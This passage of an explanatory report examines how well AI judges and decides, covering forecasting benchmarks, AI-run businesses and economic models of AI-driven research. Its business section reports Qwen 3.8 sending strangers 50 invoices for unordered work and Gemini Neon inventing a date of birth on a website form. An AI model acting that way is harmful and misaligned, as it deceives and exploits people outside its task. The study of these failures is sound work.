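| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
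| Ordinary language models | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |

Harford points out that ordinary people and ordinary language models are much closer to guessing than to perfection. But nobody could score 100 on the index with the information available, and the highest score that irreducible error allows is unknown. It could be 70 or 85.

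In July 2026 the institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

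Half of the questions come from data series such as stock prices, where AI can look up a lot of past data. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on this half too, which no AI had done before. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much.

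The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones today's AI systems are answering. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a fresher comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. These are the bot team's scores against the professionals:

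| Season | Bots' score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of −1.25 means about 1% lower.

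*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the bots in the summer contest. With a P value of 0.935, that lead is no evidence that the professionals were better, but it doesn't prove that the teams were equal either. The spring contest had only 99 shared questions, and its margin of error ran from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to the bots leading by 2.4.

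Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match and doesn't treat it as proof that bots equal the best people.

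### The objections of a company that sells forecasts

The most detailed criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses. The company would lose customers if they thought a cheap AI was just as good. Its objections still deserve an answer, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns the best that trained people can do.

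Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. The superforecasters in that baseline worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Earlier randomized trials had found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, under severe time pressure, while even a basic client job uses at least 16.

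The Metaculus contests answer part of this, because they compare today's professionals with bots on the same questions. In July, Good Judgment said that Metaculus's professionals led the AI systems "by a large margin" in every contest. In September, Metaculus published its spring analysis, titled *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. But the median of ten forecasts may not capture everything people gain from arguing with each other, so a well-run human team could still be ahead.

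Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. One of the benchmark's examples of a market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which matters little to governments. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, and none tests whether a forecaster can work out what to ask. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that did not exist.

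A more serious problem is that an AI can do fairly well on ForecastBench by copying the market price it is shown, which dates from ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that, after a correction for the number of comparisons, none did demonstrably better.

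Cassi's system and the superforecasters did best against the market. On 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, about 17% lower than the market's 0.100. Cassi's system beat the market by slightly more, on a different set of questions. Taken individually, each result would be unlikely to arise by luck (P = 0.017 and 0.004). The best AI therefore probably does more than copy the market price, though most of the entries add no information beyond it.

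Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, since an event with a 92% chance usually happens.

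### Why parity does not settle the question

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it hasn't. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, prematurely lists this prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. But an AI on its way to much greater accuracy would also pass through the human level. The bots' deficit shrank from 20 points to about 1 in less than a year, and the change since then is too small to tell whether they have slowed down.

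Matching scores can even show that there is room for improvement. If two forecasters have the same Brier score but disagree, the average of their forecasts always scores better than either of them:

Brier score of the average = their shared score − (average squared disagreement) / 4

If two forecasters typically disagree by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts improves the score by 0.2² / 4 = 0.01, about a tenth of the superforecasters' score of 0.097. Neither forecaster could have been at the limit of what their combined information allowed. In the spring contest, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is noisy, but suggests that even the best bot was making errors that other bots could correct. Adding weak bots made the team worse, and all 274 bots together scored −12 in summer.

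Errors that are all in the same direction are another sign that forecasters could do better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. If the bias is real, anyone could improve these forecasts by expecting faster progress. Some experts doubt the bias is real. Many of these questions also depend on the same trend, so a dozen misses may amount to only one or two independent mistakes.

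De Neufville thinks AI systems have obvious room to improve. They can't read some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes overconfident or miss connections. Their great advantage is the amount of work they can do. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and de Neufville says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He now suspects that people often use judgment only because a full analysis would take too long.

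An AI that beats human forecasters because it has read 200 more documents has more information, but it may not have better judgment. The profits that AI companies report may not show better judgment either. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander thinks this is partly because an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, which a person with equally good judgment would not have time to do. A contest that tested only judgment would have to give people and AI systems the same evidence. The source of the advantage hardly matters to a government that just wants the best forecast.

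### A limit that moved

Hurricane forecasting shows that the best performance so far can be mistaken for the limit of predictability. Weather is a standard example of a chaotic system, and meteorologists had spent decades improving their models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* announced a model whose three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which can give people an extra day of warning.

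An extra day is a large gain if errors grow exponentially. In the earlier invented example, where errors doubled every two days, a forecaster would have to cut the starting error by about 30% to gain one day. The gain was possible in an equally chaotic atmosphere because the older models had not used all the information in the measurements.

By September, the AI was also outperforming the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths for the second season in a row, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). The center had been using the model in its own forecasts since 2025, so on average, forecasters who could consult the AI predicted storms' paths less accurately than the AI did alone.

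When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

Political forecasting may have less room for improvement than weather forecasting. Weather follows the same physical laws everywhere, there are decades of detailed measurements to learn from, and forecasts don't change a storm's path. Wars and elections are rarer, and the people involved react to forecasts. The hurricane results are a good reason not to assume that the best human performance is the limit, but they don't show where the limit is in politics.

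### What a more accurate forecast is worth

Even a small gain in accuracy can be valuable if it changes what people do. Suppose a factory owner can pay $20,000 to protect the building from a storm that would otherwise cause $100,000 of damage. The owner faces this decision repeatedly, and a damaging storm arrives 20% of the time. Without a forecast, always protecting costs $20,000 each time, and never protecting costs the same on average (20% of $100,000).

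With a forecast, the owner should protect the building whenever the risk is above 20%, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose one forecaster sorts the occasions into two equal groups, with risks of 5% and 35%, and a better one sorts them into groups with risks of 2% and 38%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second separates dangerous cases from safe ones more sharply. The owner protects the building only in the high-risk group:

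| Forecast | Average cost in the low-risk half | Cost in the high-risk half | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $20,000 |
| 5% or 35% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $12,500 |
| 2% or 38% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| Perfect foresight | – | – | $4,000 |

With perfect foresight, the owner would pay $20,000 only on the 20% of occasions when a storm will do damage, an average of $4,000 across all occasions. The weaker forecaster provides 47% of the possible saving, and the better one provides 56%. They would score 62.9 and 64.3 on ForecastBench's index, a difference of only 1.4 points, but the owner's costs are 12% lower with the better forecaster.

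The value of extra accuracy depends heavily on the decision. If protection costs $50,000, the owner should buy it only when the risk is above 50%. Neither forecaster ever gives a risk that high, so both forecasts are worthless. If protection costs $3,000, the weaker forecaster is still no help, because they never give a risk low enough to justify skipping it. The better forecaster sometimes does, which reduces the owner's average cost from $3,000 to $2,500.

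Irreducible error also costs money. If nobody could use the available information to sort the occasions more sharply than into groups with probabilities of 2% and 38%, the lowest achievable average cost would be $11,000, and no AI could close the remaining $7,000 gap to perfect foresight.

### Forecasting the effects of one's own choices

Protecting a factory from a storm doesn't change the storm's path, so the same storm forecast applies whether or not the factory is protected. Most of a leader's decisions are harder because the leader needs to know how each option would change what happens. A chief executive considering buying a rival needs one forecast of profits with the purchase and another without it. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast.

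Alexander separates two questions that are easy to confuse. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some event occurs. A causal forecast gives the difference that the event itself would make. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession, and that the opposition party wins 80% of elections held in a recession and 40% of the others. Suppose too that the winner has no effect on the economy:

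- Chance of a recession and an opposition win: 50% × 80% = 40%
- Chance of no recession and an opposition win: 50% × 40% = 20%
- Chance of a recession if the opposition wins: 40 / (40 + 20) = 67%
- Chance of a recession if it loses: 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

Both conditional forecasts are exactly right, and a forecaster who gave them would score very well, but a voter who took the 42-point gap as the effect of electing the opposition would be completely wrong. The same problem affects studies of national leaders, because countries tend to replace leaders when the economy is weak.

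An AI could try to get around this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That is far too many for a human team, but an AI could forecast them all at modest expense. Alexander reports that at least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the AI leaves out a circumstance that matters.

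AI systems may be weaker at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about 2025, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at them, and were preparing a new test.

The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can see the effects of both options. However, the game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than a real country. Letting AI systems run real businesses is more realistic, but researchers can see only the results of the choices the AI made.

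Researchers could run the test in the real world using randomized trials. In the trial of management advice in Indian textile plants, the control group showed what would have happened without the advice. Forecasters could have predicted the effect of the advice beforehand, and researchers could then have scored their predictions. The same approach would work for prices, advertising and many public programs, but not for the largest strategic decisions, because no board will choose at random whether to buy a rival, and no government will choose at random whether to go to war.

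## How AI has done when it makes the decisions

Researchers can also test AI's judgment by putting it in charge of a business and measuring the profit. AI systems now make steady profits in a simulated business that runs for a year, but they have mostly lost money in real ones. Judgment is only part of what these tests measure because, as with human managers, the result depends on everything the AI does, including whether it can complete a sign-up form or remember last week's order.

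### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, gives AI systems businesses to run and studies what happens. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock, load the machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The test ends early if the AI fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The AI's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

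In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol was fourth with $9,619. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the top models keep working at the same rate all year and get good prices from suppliers by bargaining or looking elsewhere.

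A run takes thousands of messages, so these scores are good evidence that AI can pursue one goal through a long series of decisions. But the simulation supplies the customers, while a real business first has to get people to notice it. Simulated sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, so a well-stocked machine with sensible prices will sell things. The $15,515 score is also hard to judge without one from a good human manager in the same simulation.

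### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published a test with real customers in which three of the strongest public models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. It could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

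All 15 lost money. The losses in the table come from the data for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

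The total loss was $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first without selling anything. With only five businesses per model, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Astra and Fable about a quarter of the time.

Fable found products that people would pay for, including same-day funeral programs and energy reports for building permits. Its difficulty was the cost of finding buyers. Every sale came through Google Ads, and only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Suppose Fable had reached 4% with the same advertising, and that serving the extra customers had cost nothing:

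- Actual costs of the five businesses: $698 of revenue + $1,013 of losses = $1,711
- Revenue at the higher rate: $698 × 4 / 1.7 = $1,642
- Remaining loss: $69, or about $14 per business

If Fable had sold as well as an ordinary human business, it would have almost broken even within three days. This fits Andon Labs' conclusion, as Faisal reports it, that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

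Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs says Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was correct for this contest, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. But Astra also turned away willing customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

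The contest lasted only 77 hours, which put decisions with later benefits at a disadvantage. A new business usually has to pay for its website and first advertisements before it has regular customers, so a capable human founder might also have lost money in that time. No human managers ran the same businesses under the same rules, so the test doesn't show whether the models did worse than people would have.

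### What happened with fewer rules

The ban on contacting strangers ruled out a common way for new businesses to find customers. A few months earlier, a company called Bottleneck Labs had allowed seven models to contact strangers, and gave them $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue except $5 that one model paid itself. The models spent about $360, and running them cost around $2,800. Most chose to sit idle for over half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

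Some of the decisions were plainly bad. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit computer code and sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and canceled the invoices.

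The lack of sales is weaker evidence of whether the models chose good products, because the seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them. If each visitor had a 4% chance of buying something, there would be no sales 64% of the time (0.96¹¹).

In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a phone app for 24 hours. It made useful changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The same model averaged $9,619 in the vending simulation, where it did not have to find customers.

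### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' longest test of an AI running a physical business is a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026. An AI called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, makes the management decisions, and human baristas serve the customers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating.

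The AI did much worse at daily ordering. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order fell outside the window, the AI could no longer take it into account.

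By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the two as managers. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista who worked under both, told Nextgov/FCW for *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) that Gemini was relaxed, considered staff suggestions and did not push. He said GPT-5.5 counted stock down to the box, and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

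The AI kept making ordering mistakes under closer supervision. On the day of the reporter's visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because the AI had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. The AI had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked building when the driver had no key. A screen in the café showed that 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had fallen to 18,486, a loss of 94% in under three months.

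The switch doesn't show which model was the better manager. Gemini paid the opening costs but benefited from the café's novelty, while GPT-5.5 inherited Gemini's stock and a shrinking bank balance. Andon Labs would need to alternate the models several times, or run several cafés, to separate the manager's effect from everything else that changed. Studies of human managers solve the same problem by following many people through many workplaces.

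The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. At an illustrative 60 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in 600 kronor, less than a barista's wages for the day. Better ordering alone could not make such a café profitable. It would need many more customers, and a good human manager might also have struggled to attract them, or might have closed the café. Andon Labs also has an AI-run shop in San Francisco, which was losing money in September, although its employees were satisfied, according to *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer).

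### When people take AI's advice

An AI adviser avoids some of these difficulties because a person carries out the plan and knows practical details, such as whether the door is locked. In the best-known trial, which began in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either an AI business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The mentor used GPT-4, a model far weaker than those of 2026.

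*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in which AI advice had no clear effect on entrepreneurs' average revenue and profit over several months. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses were doing poorly lost about 8 to 10%. An early version suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. The stronger ones may also have been better at recognizing which suggestions suited their business.

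If so, the advice was most useful to people who already had good judgment. The Russian purchasing rule, by contrast, improved results only when ineffective officials applied it. An official following a rule has less to decide than an entrepreneur choosing from a list of suggestions. In the successful Indian textile trial, consultants also spent months in the plants helping managers put the new methods into practice.

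AI advice can also make experienced executives' forecasts worse. In an experiment that José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives predicted the price of Nvidia's shares a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked with colleagues, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than the other group's. But all the forecasts were for one company's shares, and if the price had risen sharply, the ChatGPT group's forecasts could have been the better ones.

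Using data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, Felipe Csaszar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models could write and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Anil Doshi and colleagues found in 2025 that single AI evaluations of business models were often inconsistent and biased, but that averaging many evaluations produced rankings similar to those of human experts. Both groups judged AI largely by whether experts liked its plans or agreed with its ratings. If an AI correctly disagreed with the experts, it would score lower for agreement, and nobody would know it was right until the businesses had succeeded or failed.

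### Why proofs are easier than profits

In the same year, 2026, AI did far better in mathematics and physics. It disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the formulas stretch space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other formulas of the same kind can always reverse them. Finding a counterexample took 87 years, but a computer can check one quickly. It calculates the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and then puts in two different lists that give the same result, which shows that the formulas can't be reversed.

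In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems and reports that a typical one might take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Two months later, a newer version of Astra decided that its best business strategy was to do almost nothing.

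Quick checking explains part of the difference. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, that attempts are independent, and that a computer can recognize a correct answer. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^*n*

An AI with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. If it can't recognize the right answer and picks one of the 500 at random, its chance of being right is still 1%. Developers also use problems with checkable answers in training, where they can automatically reward a model for each correct answer.

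A business gets feedback on its decisions slowly and from noisy data. A company needs about 800 clicks on each of two advertisements to have an 80% chance of detecting that one turns 4% of clicks into sales and the other 1.7%. Fable's five businesses had about 650 clicks in total (11 sales divided by 1.7%). No manager could have learned much about which advertisements worked from so few clicks. The simulated vending machine gives quicker feedback, because the AI can change a price and watch sales over the following weeks.

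The AI systems also did worse because they lacked information. A mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, but a café manager has to find out things like whether a driver has a key. People learn such things by being in the building. Better memory and a few cameras would probably prevent many of the café's mistakes without any improvement in judgment.

Other failures were in carrying out decisions, and some of these resulted from restrictions that people may want to keep. When a website asked for a date of birth, Fable refused to invent one, while Neon twice made one up. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. An AI with excellent business judgment could still lose money if it could not open the accounts it needed.

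But better tools would not have stopped Qwen from billing strangers or made Astra accept the Santa actor as a customer. The models made those bad choices with information they already had, which shows that AI's judgment in business is still unreliable, though not how much of the losses came from such choices. Human managers could help measure that share by running businesses through the same software, with the same money, rules and deadline, while the AI carried out their instructions. If they lost money too, the AI's poor judgment would be unlikely to explain most of the losses. If they made a profit, it would be the most likely explanation.

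## How much superhuman judgment could add to output and research

Most organizations would gain from AI whose judgment only matched a very good manager's, because few have a manager that good. An estimate of the gains can therefore start within the human range, where researchers have measured how much managers differ. Estimates for judgment beyond that range depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

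### From the average manager to the 90th percentile

Suppose every organization had a decision-maker as good as the manager at the 90th percentile, who is 1.28 standard deviations above average on a bell curve. In Fenizia's Italian offices, one standard deviation was worth 10% more output per worker:

- Gain from putting a 90th-percentile manager in every post: 1.28 × 10% = 12.8%
- Gain if the managers who are already better keep their posts: 13.3%

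Either way, the gain is about 13%, roughly what seven years of productivity growth at 1.8% a year would add. It would be a one-time rise in the level of output and would not necessarily make later growth faster.

Only this step rests on measurement, because studies of managers include plenty of people around the 90th percentile. Even so, applying the Italian figure to the whole economy takes some large assumptions. This is how the gain changes if they are wrong:

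| Assumption | Alternative | Gain under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation is worth 10% everywhere | It is worth 3%, the minimum derived for supervisors at a service company | 4% |
| The whole effect is due to judgment | Judgment accounts for half the variance, so one standard deviation of judgment is worth 7% | 9% |
| Both of these | Both alternatives hold | 3% |

A reasonable range for this step is therefore 3% to 13% if AI can do the whole job, which the AI that ran the Stockholm café could not. Higher output per worker also raises total output only if the workers it frees do other useful work, and many of the workers freed in the Italian offices retired.

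The profit figures for chief executives are harder to add up across an economy, because a firm can raise its profit at a rival's expense. Suppose a better executive adds $150 million a year, $50 million by cutting waste and $100 million by winning a competitor's customers. If the competitor loses $100 million, the two firms together gain only $50 million. If the competitor then finds an equally good executive, the customers may go back, and each firm keeps only what it saved by cutting waste. Claims per worker don't have this problem, because an office that works faster doesn't slow others down.

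### Beyond the best human

The best of about 700 managers would be roughly three standard deviations above average. Suppose an AI were twice as far above average. If returns are linear, each standard deviation adds another 10%. If returns diminish, each might add a fifth less than the one before (10%, then 8%, then 6.4%), so the total gain could never exceed 50%.

| Decision-maker | Standard deviations above average | Gain if returns are linear | Gain if returns flatten |
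|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 13% | 12% |
| Best human | 3 | 30% | 24% |
| AI twice as far above average as the best human | 6 | 60% | 37% |
| AI more than three times as far | 10 | 100% | 45% |

The two curves differ by less than half a percentage point at the 90th percentile, too little for any existing study to detect, but by 23 points at six standard deviations. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that gains could also stop near the level of the best human. In that case, AI could add at most 24% to 30%, all of it by bringing other managers up to that level. Gabaix and Landier's pay curve doesn't help here because it describes only people whom companies can hire.

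Standard deviations are also an awkward unit for measuring AI, because they describe how much people differ from one another. Nobody knows what an AI would have to do to manage an office six standard deviations better than average.

### How bottlenecks limit research

Better research could raise output for longer than better management could, because new ideas keep adding to productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analyzing the results. People can do every task, and a laboratory uses machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, only where they produce more per dollar than people do. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

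In this model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The parameter θ measures the last of these. It works like ρ in the formula for scientific teams, so a value of −1 again gives the harmonic mean. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress initially rises by a factor of

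[1 − *s*(1 − λ^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ / (θ − 1)

and *s* is the share of research spending that goes to machines. Labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets *s* at one third. With θ = −1, the formula gives these results:

| Machines' productivity at their existing tasks | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.23 times as fast |
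| 10 times | 1.68 times |
| 100 times | 2.04 times |
| Infinite | 2.25 times |

The ceiling of 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5. When machine tasks become free, the laboratory can move the third of its budget that it spent on them to human tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money. The machine tasks also no longer lower the harmonic mean, which raises progress by another factor of 1.5.

Even 2.25 is probably too high for AI that does only what machines do now, because spending on "machines" includes buildings, materials and instruments that intelligence cannot replace. If AI does half of the machine tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44. Still, if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year and stayed there, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times. But Jones warns that a burst of progress may fade as the remaining ideas become harder to find.

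### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

The ceiling rises quickly if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction *h* of their current tasks and AI is infinitely good at all the others, progress speeds up by a factor of

[*h*(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*)

The middle column below uses Jones's main assumption about bottlenecks. The other two apply the same formula to weaker and stronger ones.

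| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | Stronger bottlenecks (θ = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With harmonic-mean bottlenecks, an AI that did half of the tasks people do now would fall just short of that speed even if it were infinitely productive. At 60% of the tasks, it would have to be about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about 10 times. Taking over more tasks helps so much because the tasks people still do limit overall progress, however productive the AI is at the others.

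By this reasoning, superhuman judgment alone would add little. If choosing questions and experiments takes 5% of a laboratory's budget, infinite productivity at that task would speed up progress by about 11% (a factor of 1 / 0.95²).

### Is judgment just another task?

Jones bases the value θ = −1 mainly on the study of scientific teams, which found bottlenecks in every field it examined. Because that study compared teams of people, and machines may combine with people differently, Jones also appeals to experience. A computer can finish in a minute a regression calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. Physicists and biologists have had instruments far better than human senses for decades, also without a comparable jump in progress.

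These examples are convincing for calculation and measurement, but judgment may work differently, because choosing better experiments reduces the other work a laboratory has to do. Suppose an average team needs 20 experiments to find a useful drug, and a team with better judgment needs 10. The second team uses half as many technicians, instruments and chemicals per discovery, so with the same budget it makes discoveries twice as fast, rather than 11% faster. But if even a perfect researcher needs one experiment to confirm the answer, judgment can make a laboratory at most 20 times as productive as an average team's.

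### Research taste

AI researchers call this skill research taste. It covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses it to forecast how quickly AI could improve itself. In the model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste and goes beyond it. Faster coding eventually stops helping much because the project runs short of computing power for experiments, but better taste still helps by getting more out of each experiment.

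The model's fastest scenarios usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's abilities faster than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat taste as a separate skill, and notes that progress could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes AI research far more efficient.

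In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which maintains the model, updated its authors' estimates of taste:

| Forecaster | Best researcher's taste compared with the median researcher's | Slope of AI's improvement in taste |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 4 times (previously 3.7) | 2.3 (previously 2.1) |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 times | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 4 times | 3 |

A higher slope means that AI's taste improves faster as its general capability increases. With Kokotajlo's values, taste doubles with every gain of about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. Leading AI systems have been gaining about 15 points a year, so taste would double roughly every six months.

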